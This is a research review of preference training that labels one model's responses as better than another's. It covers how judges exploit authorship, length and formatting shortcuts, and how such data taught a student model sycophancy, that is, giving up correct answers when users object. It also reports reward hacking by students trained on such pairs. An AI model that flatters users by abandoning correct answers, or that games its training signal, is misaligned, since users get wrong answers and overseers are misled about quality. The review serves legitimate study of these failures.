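*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives another reason to prefer a trained reward model to a raw ratio. It compares judges that score by log ratio with judges that have a separate scoring layer, using the same data, loss and starting model. The ratio judges relied more on superficial cues from individual tokens and often did worse on new data.

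### Tests that a judge can pass by recognising the author

*RewardBench* (2024) takes some of its conversation pairs from a strong and a weak model. People checked the pairs by hand, which removed most of those in which the weaker model wrote the better response. The answer key should therefore be reliable, but the stronger model wrote the better response in nearly all of the remaining pairs. A judge that recognised the author would get them right without assessing the responses. This makes the *Dr. SoW* ratio's 92.2% on Chat, the easier conversation section, weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks.

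Two studies measured how well a judge can perform using authorship alone. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), which examines benchmarks of generated videos, a predictor told only which two systems made the clips matched 74.1% to 78.2% of the labels. It beat VideoReward, a trained reward model, on every benchmark examined. *Style over Substance* (2026) reports the same problem for descriptions of emotion. A predictor given only the names of the systems scored 65.5, and a fine-tuned judge given the descriptions scored 66.5. When the researchers shuffled the names, the predictor's score fell to 47.3.

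The source of a text is easy to detect. In the emotion data, a simple classifier based on word frequencies was 99.5% accurate at identifying which of seven systems wrote a description, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. A reward model with billions of parameters should also be able to identify the source easily.

However, a judge can recognise the stronger model without relying on style. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, length and other simple features of the writing did not reliably predict a model's ability, while judges that compared whole solutions did much better. In science, coding and cybersecurity, their predictions got worse when the researchers hid the models' reasoning. A source-trained judge could likewise learn to notice careful reasoning. But all the solutions in that study were correct, so a judge with this skill would also favour the stronger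 model when the two answers are equally good.

The language model a judge was built on can also distort a test. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. If the better responses in a test come mostly from that model's family, the judge's score on the test will be too high.

### Tests that separate quality from authorship

A test can separate instruction following from polish by making the worse response look better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which only one response follows the user's instruction. In some pairs, the response that ignores the instruction is more polished. A judge that has learned to associate polish with the stronger model should do badly on these pairs. Even the best judges tested in the paper had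 substantial room for improvement.

*RightDiff* (2026) describes RM-Bench as combining planted errors with responses restyled to look more polished, so a judge scores well only by putting substance first. On RewardBench's ChatHard section, which consists of adversarial instructions, the *Dr. SoW* ratio scored 60.5%. The version with added instructions scored 56.8%, even though the added instructions helped in the other three sections. These results are the clearest sign that much of the ratio's accuracy elsewhere comes from cues that usually accompany quality.

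Another approach is to take both responses from one model, so that the judge can't use authorship as a clue. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) does this with hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Only one response in each pair reaches the correct answer, so the label depends on correctness rather than taste. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models scored between 59% and 64%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

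Judges have improved a great deal since then. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists JudgeBench scores for recent language models, including Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B, that mostly fall between 75 and 94. But these are general-purpose models acting as judges. Nobody appears to have published a JudgeBench score for a judge trained only on strong-over-weak pairs, which is a serious gap in the evidence for the third premise because such a judge is most likely to fail on this kind of test.

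A rougher test can also use existing data. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) keeps only the RewardBench 2 questions whose four answers all come from models of similar size, which removes the most obvious clue. A developer with an answer key could go further and collect the reversed pairs, in which the weaker source is right and the stronger one is wrong. In the greeting example, the source-trained judge got 19% of those right. A real judge that did much better than 50% on them would have learned more than how to tell which source wrote an answer.

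### How source-trained judges have performed

ALMoST's reward model reached 65.2% accuracy on human comparisons between replies that usually came from one model, but only after two filters removed most of the source-labelled pairs. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) ran a cleaner test. They collected answers from GPT-4, used SFT to make a small model imitate them, and trained reward models on different combinations of sources. Some combinations used GPT-4's answers as the chosen responses and the small model's as the rejected responses. Another used only the small model, with its answers after SFT chosen over its answers before SFT.

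Each reward model then picked the best of several answers, all from the small model after SFT. The judge trained on the before-and-after pairs performed best. The researchers had predicted this because they expected a judge trained on GPT-4's answers to learn GPT-4's verb choices and formatting. In comparisons scored by GPT-4, the best source-trained judge's picks beat a human-preference reward model's picks 42% to 23% on harmlessness, with the rest tied, but lost 38% to 32% on helpfulness.

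These results are encouraging for labels that require only the original GPT-4 answers. However, GPT-4 also scored the comparisons, which could favour a judge derived from its own answers, and the small models were GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The result also looks inconsistent with the weak SFT-over-base signal in *Dr. SoW*, possibly because Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned their models on the same task they tested, while the SFT model in *Dr. SoW* was trained on general instructions.

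Li and colleagues report that training on mismatched sources failed. They trained a scoring layer to prefer human descriptions of images to a model's descriptions of the same images. On a benchmark of image-related responses, the layer was right only 36% of the time, well below chance. When choosing among several descriptions by one model, it picked those with more invented details.

One solution still used source labels but made the sources much more similar. A script takes a human caption, such as "two brown horses beside a red fence", and changes one word, making the fence blue. The original is the chosen response and the altered copy is the rejected one. Author, style and length stay almost the same, while accuracy changes. A scoring layer trained this way on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o on one benchmark and roughly matched it on two others. When the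 rejected caption came from a different image, the scoring layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model.

When a source-trained judge guides a student's training, the answers it has to score also change as the student learns. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that was trained to tell a teacher's answers from a student's, then kept fixed while the student trained against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. Retraining the judge as the student changed kept training stable for thousands of steps. Ma and colleagues improved on this by keeping some of the student's older answers in the judge's training data. With GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, their students gained 1.7 to 5.3 percentage points over their starting models.

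In these methods the developer wants the student to resemble the teacher, so the judge is meant to recognise authorship. Imitation means the student will pick up the teacher's habits as well as its strengths. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to image generation, using a few hundred examples of the desired output instead of a teacher.

Authorship labels can also be useful for training a judge before it learns from human preferences. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model to tell whether two responses came from the same model, with no indication of which model was better. People then ranked sets of three responses, all written by the same model, and the reward model learned from those rankings which differences to reward. An 8-billion-parameter model trained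 with this reward model averaged 63.2% over 20 benchmarks, up from 56.5% before training. It reached 60.8% when the reward model had skipped the authorship stage.

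## Length, formatting and sycophancy as unintended signals

A reward model can learn to recognise authorship only if the two authors write in detectably different ways. Length and formatting are the easiest differences to measure, and training that rewards authorship will reward them too. Curci and colleagues measured both in pairs labelled by model size and trained students on the results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a more harmful habit, giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

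### How well one habit predicts the label

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Suppose someone guesses the label from that feature alone, picking the response that has it and tossing a coin when both or neither do. If the chosen model shows the feature in a share $p_C$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_R$, and the two write independently, the guess is right with probability

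$$p_C(1-p_R) + \tfrac12\big[p_C\,p_R + (1-p_C)(1-p_R)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_C - p_R)$$

The first term covers pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, and the bracket covers the ties. When the rejected model shows the feature more often, the guesser picks the response without it, so only the size of the gap matters.

Suppose the chosen model uses bulleted lists in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%, independently of each other. In 56% of pairs, only the chosen response has a list. In 6%, only the rejected one does, and the other 38% are ties. Guessing that the response with a list is the chosen one, and guessing at random in ties, is right in 56% plus half of 38% of pairs, which is 75%.

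The formula applies to any yes-or-no feature, including correctness. If the chosen model is right 70% of the time and the rejected model 40%, correctness predicts the label in only 65% of pairs, so the lists predict it better. Three independent habits with the same 80-to-30 gap would together predict the label about 90% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the gap is a fixed property of the two models.

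Averages across subjects can hide a formatting difference between the chosen and rejected models. Suppose the chosen model uses lists in 70% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its letters, while the rejected model uses them in 20% of its mathematics answers and 70% of its letters. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use lists 45% of the time. Within each subject, however, the presence or absence of a list still predicts the label 75% of the time. Because the student sees the prompt, it can learn to use lists in mathematics answers and avoid them in letters.

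### The larger model usually writes more

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute. In the original data, many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. The researchers instead had five pairs of models answer the same prompts, always labelled the larger model's response as chosen, and compared response lengths.

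| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, judged | Many models, judged | 55.3% | +64 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | +510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | +524 |
| Gemma2-27B | Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | +723 |
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B | OLMo2-1B | 43.8% | −8 |

In the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the longer response is labeled as preferred more than four times in five. The judged data have a much weaker bias toward longer responses, and the OLMo 2 pairs have almost none.

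The most common case is probably a strong model that is also wordy, for two reasons. First, a stronger model can add correct details and show its working, as in some of the pairs that Geng and colleagues read, so some of the extra length improves the response. Second, people and judge models tend to rate longer responses higher. Preference training on these ratings makes chat models wordier, and a developer who uses chat ratings to pick the model that writes the chosen responses is then more likely to pick a wordy one.

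Weak models can also write longer responses than strong ones, because they sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. In all three of Geng and colleagues' small-model datasets, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. The averages were 709 and 777 tokens in their best dataset, and 777 and 1,318 in the one that paired Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers suspect runaway repetition. If 5% of the rejected responses in the best dataset ran to 2,000 tokens, the rest would average about 712, nearly the same as the chosen ones. Average length is therefore a poor guide to which response is longer in a typical pair. Curci and colleagues discarded truncated responses, which removes most of these runaways and makes the larger model's wordiness easier to see.

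### Formatting gives the author away at equal length

To look for signals other than length in the OLMo 2 pairs, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features of responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The features included bold text, bulleted and numbered lists, a box around the final answer, a row of hash signs before it, and the number of mathematical symbols. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using only these features.

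The researchers report the classifier's performance as AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier reached 83% on an OLMo 2 pair with almost no difference in length, and 100% on another pair that they picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

The markers may be part of what the task requires. A stronger model may be better at following a required format, and a student should learn that. Curci and colleagues argue that a required marker would appear in both responses and so predict nothing, but this is true only when both responses follow the format. They also give no comparable figure for the judged data, so the classifier shows that formatting identifies the author in these pairs, but not how much worse these pairs are than ordinary preference data.

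### What the students gained

Curci and colleagues trained each student for 1,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. The table gives the change in each student's average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The five single pairs are those in the length table, and the last column is for a mixture of nine models.

| Student | Judged data | Qwen3-4B over 0.6B | Average of five single pairs | Nine models |
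|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | Not tested | Not tested |

All six students did better with the judged data than with the first Qwen3 pair, which left three of them worse than before. But Mistral-7B gained 0.80 points from the Gemma pair and 0.53 from one of the OLMo 2 pairs, slightly more than from the judged data.

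These students were finished chat models, and the prompts came from another model's training, so the researchers repeated the test with OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the prompts were meant for. Its average over four benchmarks was 38.75% before preference training. Training on the judged data raised that average by 4.80 points, while training on the five single pairs changed it by −0.14 points on average. The two Qwen3 pairs raised it slightly (+0.46 and +0.67), and the Gemma and OLMo 2 pairs all lowered it. Instruction following improved by 7.8 points with the judged data and fell by 0.3 points with the single pairs.

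Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the student's implicit score is higher for the chosen response. During training, it was about 27% higher on the single pairs than on the judged data. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the student improves on the training objective but not on the benchmarks.

High reward accuracy fits the idea that the students learned shortcuts, but doesn't prove it alone. The researchers assume that the quality difference within pairs is the same in both datasets, but the responses are different, and a response from Qwen3-32B may be easier to tell from one by Qwen3-0.6B simply because it is much better. The benchmark results are stronger evidence of shortcuts, since a student that had learned mainly about quality should have improved more.

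### Mixing nine generators

If an unintended signal comes from two models' fixed habits, using more models should weaken it. Across a mixture of pairs, how accurately a single feature predicts the label depends on the average gap in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. A habit that appears equally often in both no longer predicts the label.

Curci and colleagues tested this with nine models but no judge. They ranked the models by their scores on instruction following, school mathematics and short programs, then sorted them into three tiers:

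- **High:** Gemma2-27B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.
- **Middle:** OLMo2-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-7B.
- **Low:** Tülu-2-7B, Yi-6B and Qwen2-0.5B.

For each prompt, a script picked two tiers at random, picked one model from each, and labelled the response from the higher tier as chosen. These are still source labels, but the tiers are based on a benchmark ranking instead of model size.

The mixture beat the average single pair for three of the four students, closing between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the judged data. It closed none of the gap for Mistral-7B. Most of the improvement was in instruction following, where gains ranged from 2.3 to 9.1 points. Qwen1.5-4B's average on the other six benchmarks fell by 0.9 points.

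The tiers explain part of why the repair was incomplete. Middle-tier models appear equally often on both sides, so their habits cancel. High-tier models are never rejected and low-tier models are never chosen. If every model in a tier were equally likely to appear, the remaining gap for any habit would be

$$\tfrac23\,\big(p_{\text{high}} - p_{\text{low}}\big)$$

where each $p$ is the average rate in that tier. If the high tier uses bold text in 80% of responses and the low tier in 30%, bold text still predicts the label 67% of the time. With these tiers, a habit shared by strong models survives, however many models each tier contains. Curci and colleagues acknowledge the same limit when stronger models generally write longer answers.

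The mixture also brought in new models and probably wider quality gaps, so diversity may not explain all of the gain. A cleaner comparison used seven of the eight models from the single pairs. Three large models wrote all the chosen responses, and four smaller ones wrote all the rejected ones. That raised the average by 0.2 to 0.4 points for three students and left the fourth unchanged. Diversity seems to help, but the effect is small when each model's responses are always chosen or always rejected.

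### Why the 2025 result came out differently

In 2025, Geng and colleagues found that a single pair matched judged data for a Tülu student and an OLMo 2 student. Their experiments differ from Curci and colleagues' in several ways.

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, after SFT only | Six chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a 1-billion model after SFT only |
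| Single pairs compared with judged data | Mainly Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | Qwen3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 pairs |
| Size of chosen model relative to rejected | 2 times | 3 to 53 times |
| Prompts | From the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 7B preference data | From the OLMo 2 1B preference data |
| Length of chosen responses | Shorter on average | Longer in the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, about equal in the OLMo 2 pairs |

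The studies disagree even on benchmarks they share, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the conflict. On GSM8K, the Qwen 2.5 pair raised OLMo-2-7B's score from 73.5% to 80.6%, while Curci and colleagues' five pairs raised OLMo2-1B's by an average of half a point. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, OLMo-2-7B gained 5 points and OLMo2-1B lost 0.3.

Many of the later students were finished chat models with less left to learn, but this doesn't fully explain the harm. OLMo2-1B-SFT was at the same stage of training as the students in the 2025 study, and it gained a lot from judged data. Length can't be the whole reason either, because the OLMo 2 pairs had no length gap and still did harm.

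Learning rates may partly explain the weak early results from single pairs. Curci and colleagues found that rates that suited the judged data often badly damaged students trained on single pairs. They first compared the two kinds of data using the same range of rates, and only later tried lower rates for the single pairs. They take this sensitivity as a further sign of shortcut learning, but it also means the earliest results may understate what single pairs can do.

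The most likely remaining causes are the pair of generators and the size of the student. Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B are close in size and may share more habits than Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B do. A 1-billion-parameter student may also have more trouble learning from subtle differences in quality, so it learns from the obvious ones instead. Training the small student on the Qwen 2.5 pair would help separate these explanations, but neither team did this. For now, the 2025 result shows that a single pair can match a judge, but the 2026 result shows that developers can't rely on this happening.

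### Measuring sycophantic agreement

Extra length and bold text mostly waste a reader's time. The fourth premise, that anything else the model learns in training is harmless, is harder to defend when a learned habit makes its answers wrong.

Blank and colleagues define sycophantic agreement as changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. In the second turn, the user challenges the answer without suggesting another. The 11 challenges range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophancy rate is the share of 1,000 questions on which the model switches to a wrong answer, averaged over the challenges.

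All 49 models and training checkpoints in the study answered these 1,000 questions correctly on the first turn, so a switch is unlikely to come from ignorance. This condition also selects for easy questions, and only 1,032 of the exam's 14,042 met it.

The student, OLMo-3-7B, had a rate of 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the last stage of reinforcement learning. Most of its preference data was split equally between two kinds of pairs. In one kind, Qwen3-32B always wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. When the researchers trained the SFT model on each kind separately, the source-labelled pairs raised the rate to 38.1% and the judged pairs raised it to 21.1%.

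Accuracy on the full MMLU exam, which tests knowledge, rose from 56.3% after SFT to 57.7% after training on the source-labelled pairs, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen a small improvement.

How often the student switches its answer depends heavily on how the user objects. After DPO, it switched on none of the questions under one challenge and on 92% under another. Preference training made it much more likely to switch under general pressure, but had little effect in a separate test where the user named a specific wrong option as the right answer. The SFT model already switched to that option 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.7% after DPO.

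### Fifteen pairs of teachers

To see where the sycophancy came from, Blank and colleagues generated new responses with nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and trained 15 more students on different pairs. For each pair, they divided the chosen model's sycophancy rate by the rejected model's and used the natural logarithm of the result to predict how sycophantic the student would become. This log ratio is a rough proxy for the density ratio that a source-trained judge learns to score. It explained about three quarters of the variation between students ($R^2 = 0.76$).

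The table shows four of the pairs in both orders. All figures are sycophancy rates, and the student started at 12.5%.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model | Rejected model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B over 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3 1B over 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
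| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

In the first row, the student ended up nearly three times as sycophantic as the model that wrote its chosen responses. Preference training can similarly make a student better at mathematics than its teachers. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated the sycophancy, so the effect comes from the difference between the two models, not from the prompts or DPO in general.

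In most of these families, the larger model is also more sycophantic, so it is hard to tell whether the student learns from the gap in sycophancy or from something else that comes with size. The OLMo 2 pair separates the two because its larger model is less sycophantic. With this pair, labelling by size barely changed the student and reversing the labels made it worse, which supports Blank and colleagues' explanation.

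The last pair in the table shows the opposite pattern. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet preferring its responses doubled the student's sycophancy rate, and preferring the smaller model's responses halved it. Something associated with the stronger model, other than its measured sycophancy, must have contributed.

One possible explanation is that a model that gets better at following instructions may also follow the instruction "Correct yourself immediately." The smallest Qwen3 model's behaviour fits this explanation. It almost never changed its answer under a general challenge, but when the user named a wrong option, it gave in 59.1% of the time, compared with 54.0% for Qwen3-32B. Its low rate under general challenges may reflect a tendency to repeat itself more than firmness about the facts. Blank and colleagues did not test this explanation.

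The correlation is also partly due to the reversed pairs. A developer using size labels always prefers the larger model, and for the ten pairs in that order, the reported rates give an $R^2$ of about 0.58. That relationship is still useful, but it leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing two models with similar sycophancy. This safeguard is doubtful, because in their own results the student's rate also rose to 21.9% with two small Llama models whose rates were 26.3% and 24.2%.

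The result also held with a different student. The official Tülu 3 model's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during preference training on judged data. When the researchers regenerated the responses to the same prompts with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

### Why removing bad examples didn't work

Blank and colleagues found hardly any pairs in the OLMo 3 preference data that a developer could delete to prevent sycophancy. Only about 4% of the data contained more than one turn of conversation. Just 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the chosen response did not give in to a false objection in any of them.

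They also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response endorsed the user's opinion. It found endorsement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Taken individually, the pairs would train a student model to contradict users who are wrong.

The researchers then tried two automatic methods of finding harmful pairs. One of them, probe-based data attribution, compares the change in a model's internal activations during training with the difference between the two responses in each pair. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 best-matching pairs eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing as many as 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy.

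Logit-linear selection uses an instruction that describes the unwanted behaviour, in this case one telling the model to yield to social pressure. It picks the pairs in which the instruction makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Students trained on the top 25,000 pairs were no more sycophantic than students trained on a random 25,000. With more aggressive training settings, they were more sycophantic by less than three points. The method did work on an older preference dataset that was not built from a single pair of models.

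These failures suggest that each pair contributes a little. The student's rate rose from 14.3% with 10,000 source-labelled pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Using less data would limit the damage, but the student would also learn less of everything else.

It remains unclear what carries the signal. The loss compares whole responses, so a student can learn many small differences in tone and word choice even if no pair contains the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate of the behaviour to only 21.3%, while six other preference methods raised it to between 32% and 45%. Using the rejected responses as well evidently strengthens the effect.

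### What length-normalised losses can remove

Standard DPO sums the change in log-probability over every token of a response. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses share a style, and training makes every token in that style 1% more likely. If the chosen response has 600 tokens and the rejected one has 300, their total log-probabilities rise by about 6 and 3. The loss improves even though the student has learned nothing about which response is better.

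A length-normalised loss uses the average change per token instead:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Both responses in the example now score the same. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes this as removing the bias that arises when a score gap partly reflects length.

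Length normalisation removes only the part of the length bias that comes from adding up more tokens. If the chosen response is longer in 82% of pairs, the rejected response still usually stops earlier, so a student can still lower the loss by becoming less likely to stop. The student can also still learn from differences in lists, bold text and stock phrases. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised loss throughout, and their single pairs still did badly. The OLMo 3 training that Blank and colleagues studied also normalised by length, and the student still became sycophantic.

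Normalisation can also have drawbacks. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) gives some tokens more influence than others, and adding normalisation to its method clearly lowered scores on two conversation benchmarks. The normalised version also had a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model, which may explain part of the drop.

### What length-matched pairs can remove

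Keeping only pairs of similar length directly reduces the correlation between length and preference, so neither a reward model nor a student can gain much by favoring longer responses. ALMoST's length filter strengthened that correlation, because it removed only pairs whose chosen response was shorter.

Matching pairs on length makes the dataset smaller and less typical. In half of the Qwen3-4B pairs, the chosen response is at least 510 characters longer, so a strict rule would discard many of them. The remaining pairs would probably over-represent prompts with short answers. Matching can also discard good responses, because showing the working makes some responses both longer and better.

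Two models' responses can still differ in other ways when their lengths match. The two OLMo 2 pairs already had similar lengths, but a classifier could still identify the chosen response from formatting alone. OLMo2-1B-SFT lost 0.4 and 0.9 points when trained on these pairs.

Another approach is to put the unwanted feature into the loss. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this for human annotators who favour some attribute $\delta$, which is 1 if a response has it and 0 if it doesn't. Their loss on a pair is

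$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + b\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

The number $b$ is learned during training and measures how much the annotators favour the attribute. When the chosen response has the attribute and the rejected one lacks it, a positive $b$ explains part of the win, so the student learns less from the pair.

On data where researchers had planted biases, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. On real human comparisons, it removed about half of the extra length. The method only works for attributes that the developer declares in advance. When the researchers planted two biases and declared one, the student kept the undeclared bias and part of the declared one.

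Ferrara and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone can't show whether an attribute is a merit or a bias that all the annotators share, so somebody has to decide how often the student should show that attribute. The problem is at least as serious for source labels, because a single rule assigns all of them, leaving no disagreement between labellers to learn from.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) adds ties, which are comparisons between equally good responses, to the training data. It selects the ties most likely to reduce the student's reliance on irrelevant features. For example, training on a tie between a long and a short version of the same answer discourages the student from rewarding length. But source labels don't identify ties, so the developer would have to construct them or use a judge to find them.

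### When correcting one habit strengthens another

Some corrections for length bias go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions, while some of the best recent ones penalised correct answers for being wordy.

A correction can also push the student towards a different fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted points for every token it wrote. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the change. When a model loses points for hedges and explanations, a short, certain answer scores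 better even if it is wrong.

This experiment used a trained reward model, not source labels, but the same thing could happen wherever several habits predict the label. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has only moved the bias. They surveyed 30 published methods and found too little reported evidence to tell which had happened in any of them. They advise measuring what the optimised model writes, including its length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Developers who use source labels have particular reason to do so, because neither reading the OLMo 3 preference pairs nor checking the student's MMLU score would have revealed the rise in sycophancy.

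## Mixed-model datasets: ranking by size, by judge or by both

When several models answer each prompt, the developer needs a rule for turning their responses into preference pairs. The developer can rank the models once and apply that order to every prompt, or have a judge rank the responses to each prompt. Olmo 3 combines the two methods, and its experiments are the most useful comparison because they test each kind of data on the same student.

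### A fixed order of three OpenAI models

*Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) ranks GPT-4 above ChatGPT and ChatGPT above InstructGPT. The order comes from win rates on AlpacaEval, not parameter counts, but GPT-4 was the judge and may have favoured its own answers.

A judge would have been expensive at the scale they had in mind. They estimated that having GPT-4 label 5 million examples, the number used for Microsoft's Orca model, would cost $150,000, or three cents an example, which is close to the estimate for Tülu 3.

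All three models answered 52,000 instructions, and a LLaMA-7B student was trained with DPO on each possible pairing. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the student to a LLaMA model trained to imitate ChatGPT.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's win rate over rejected model | Student's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% |
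| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the widest pairing, GPT-4 over InstructGPT, worked best because it had the fewest wrong labels, but the quality of the chosen answers seems to have mattered more. Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 as the chosen model added 11 points, while replacing ChatGPT with InstructGPT as the rejected model added 3.6. GPT-4 over ChatGPT also beat ChatGPT over InstructGPT, despite the narrower gap. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in data ranked by a judge.

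Plain imitation of GPT-4 reached 61.2%, higher than any of the three. DPO was more useful once imitation had stopped helping. A student that had imitated ChatGPT and then made three passes through GPT-4's answers reached 72.8%, and one pass of DPO raised that to 77.3%. DPO also helped the 13-billion-parameter Orca model, which had already learned from GPT-4, raising its win rate against ChatGPT from 50.8% to 55.0%. More SFT on GPT-4's answers instead gave 50.4%.

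The same pairs failed as training data for a reward model. A student trained with PPO against that reward model won none of its comparisons. When asked to make a fried rice recipe vegan, the student wrote gibberish, which the reward model scored at 34.6, compared with 22.2 for a coherent recipe. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned differences in vocabulary between GPT-4 and InstructGPT.

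This is what we would expect if the third premise failed, but the PPO setup may also be part of the cause. With two outside reward models, the students wrote coherent text but won only 36.1% of comparisons against their starting model.

### Starting with the easy pairs

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the training pairs matters. They called a pair easy if it preferred GPT-4's response to InstructGPT's, because the gap between those models is wide, and hard if it preferred ChatGPT's response to InstructGPT's. The share of hard pairs rose linearly from zero to 100% over one pass through the data. They also ran this schedule in reverse, then repeated both directions with GPT-4's response always chosen and the rejected model changing.

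The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and on 218 prompts from the WizardLM test. The opponents are LLaMA models that imitated ChatGPT or GPT-4.

| Pairs during training | AlpacaEval, against ChatGPT imitator | WizardLM, against ChatGPT imitator | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 imitator | WizardLM, against GPT-4 imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy throughout | 70.4% | 66.2% | 58.7% | 51.9% |
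| Chosen model changes, easy first | 72.5% | 71.3% | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| Chosen model changes, hard first | 68.8% | 74.1% | 56.8% | 47.4% |
| Rejected model changes, easy first | 67.3% | 75.0% | 57.4% | 51.4% |
| Rejected model changes, hard first | 70.1% | 72.7% | 56.0% | 49.5% |

The researchers conclude that starting with easy pairs helps. It did better in all four comparisons against the GPT-4 imitator, but won two and lost two against the ChatGPT imitator. Most of the differences are about three points or less, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. More recently, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied the same idea to judged pairs, putting those with wide score gaps first. It reports that 5,000 pairs with wide gaps trained a better student than 5,000 with narrow ones.

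### SmolLM3 used a different method for each mode

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. For direct answers, its developers used the judged Tülu 3 data. For reasoning, they generated new pairs in which Qwen3-32B always wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. They trained on both with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that they found more stable.

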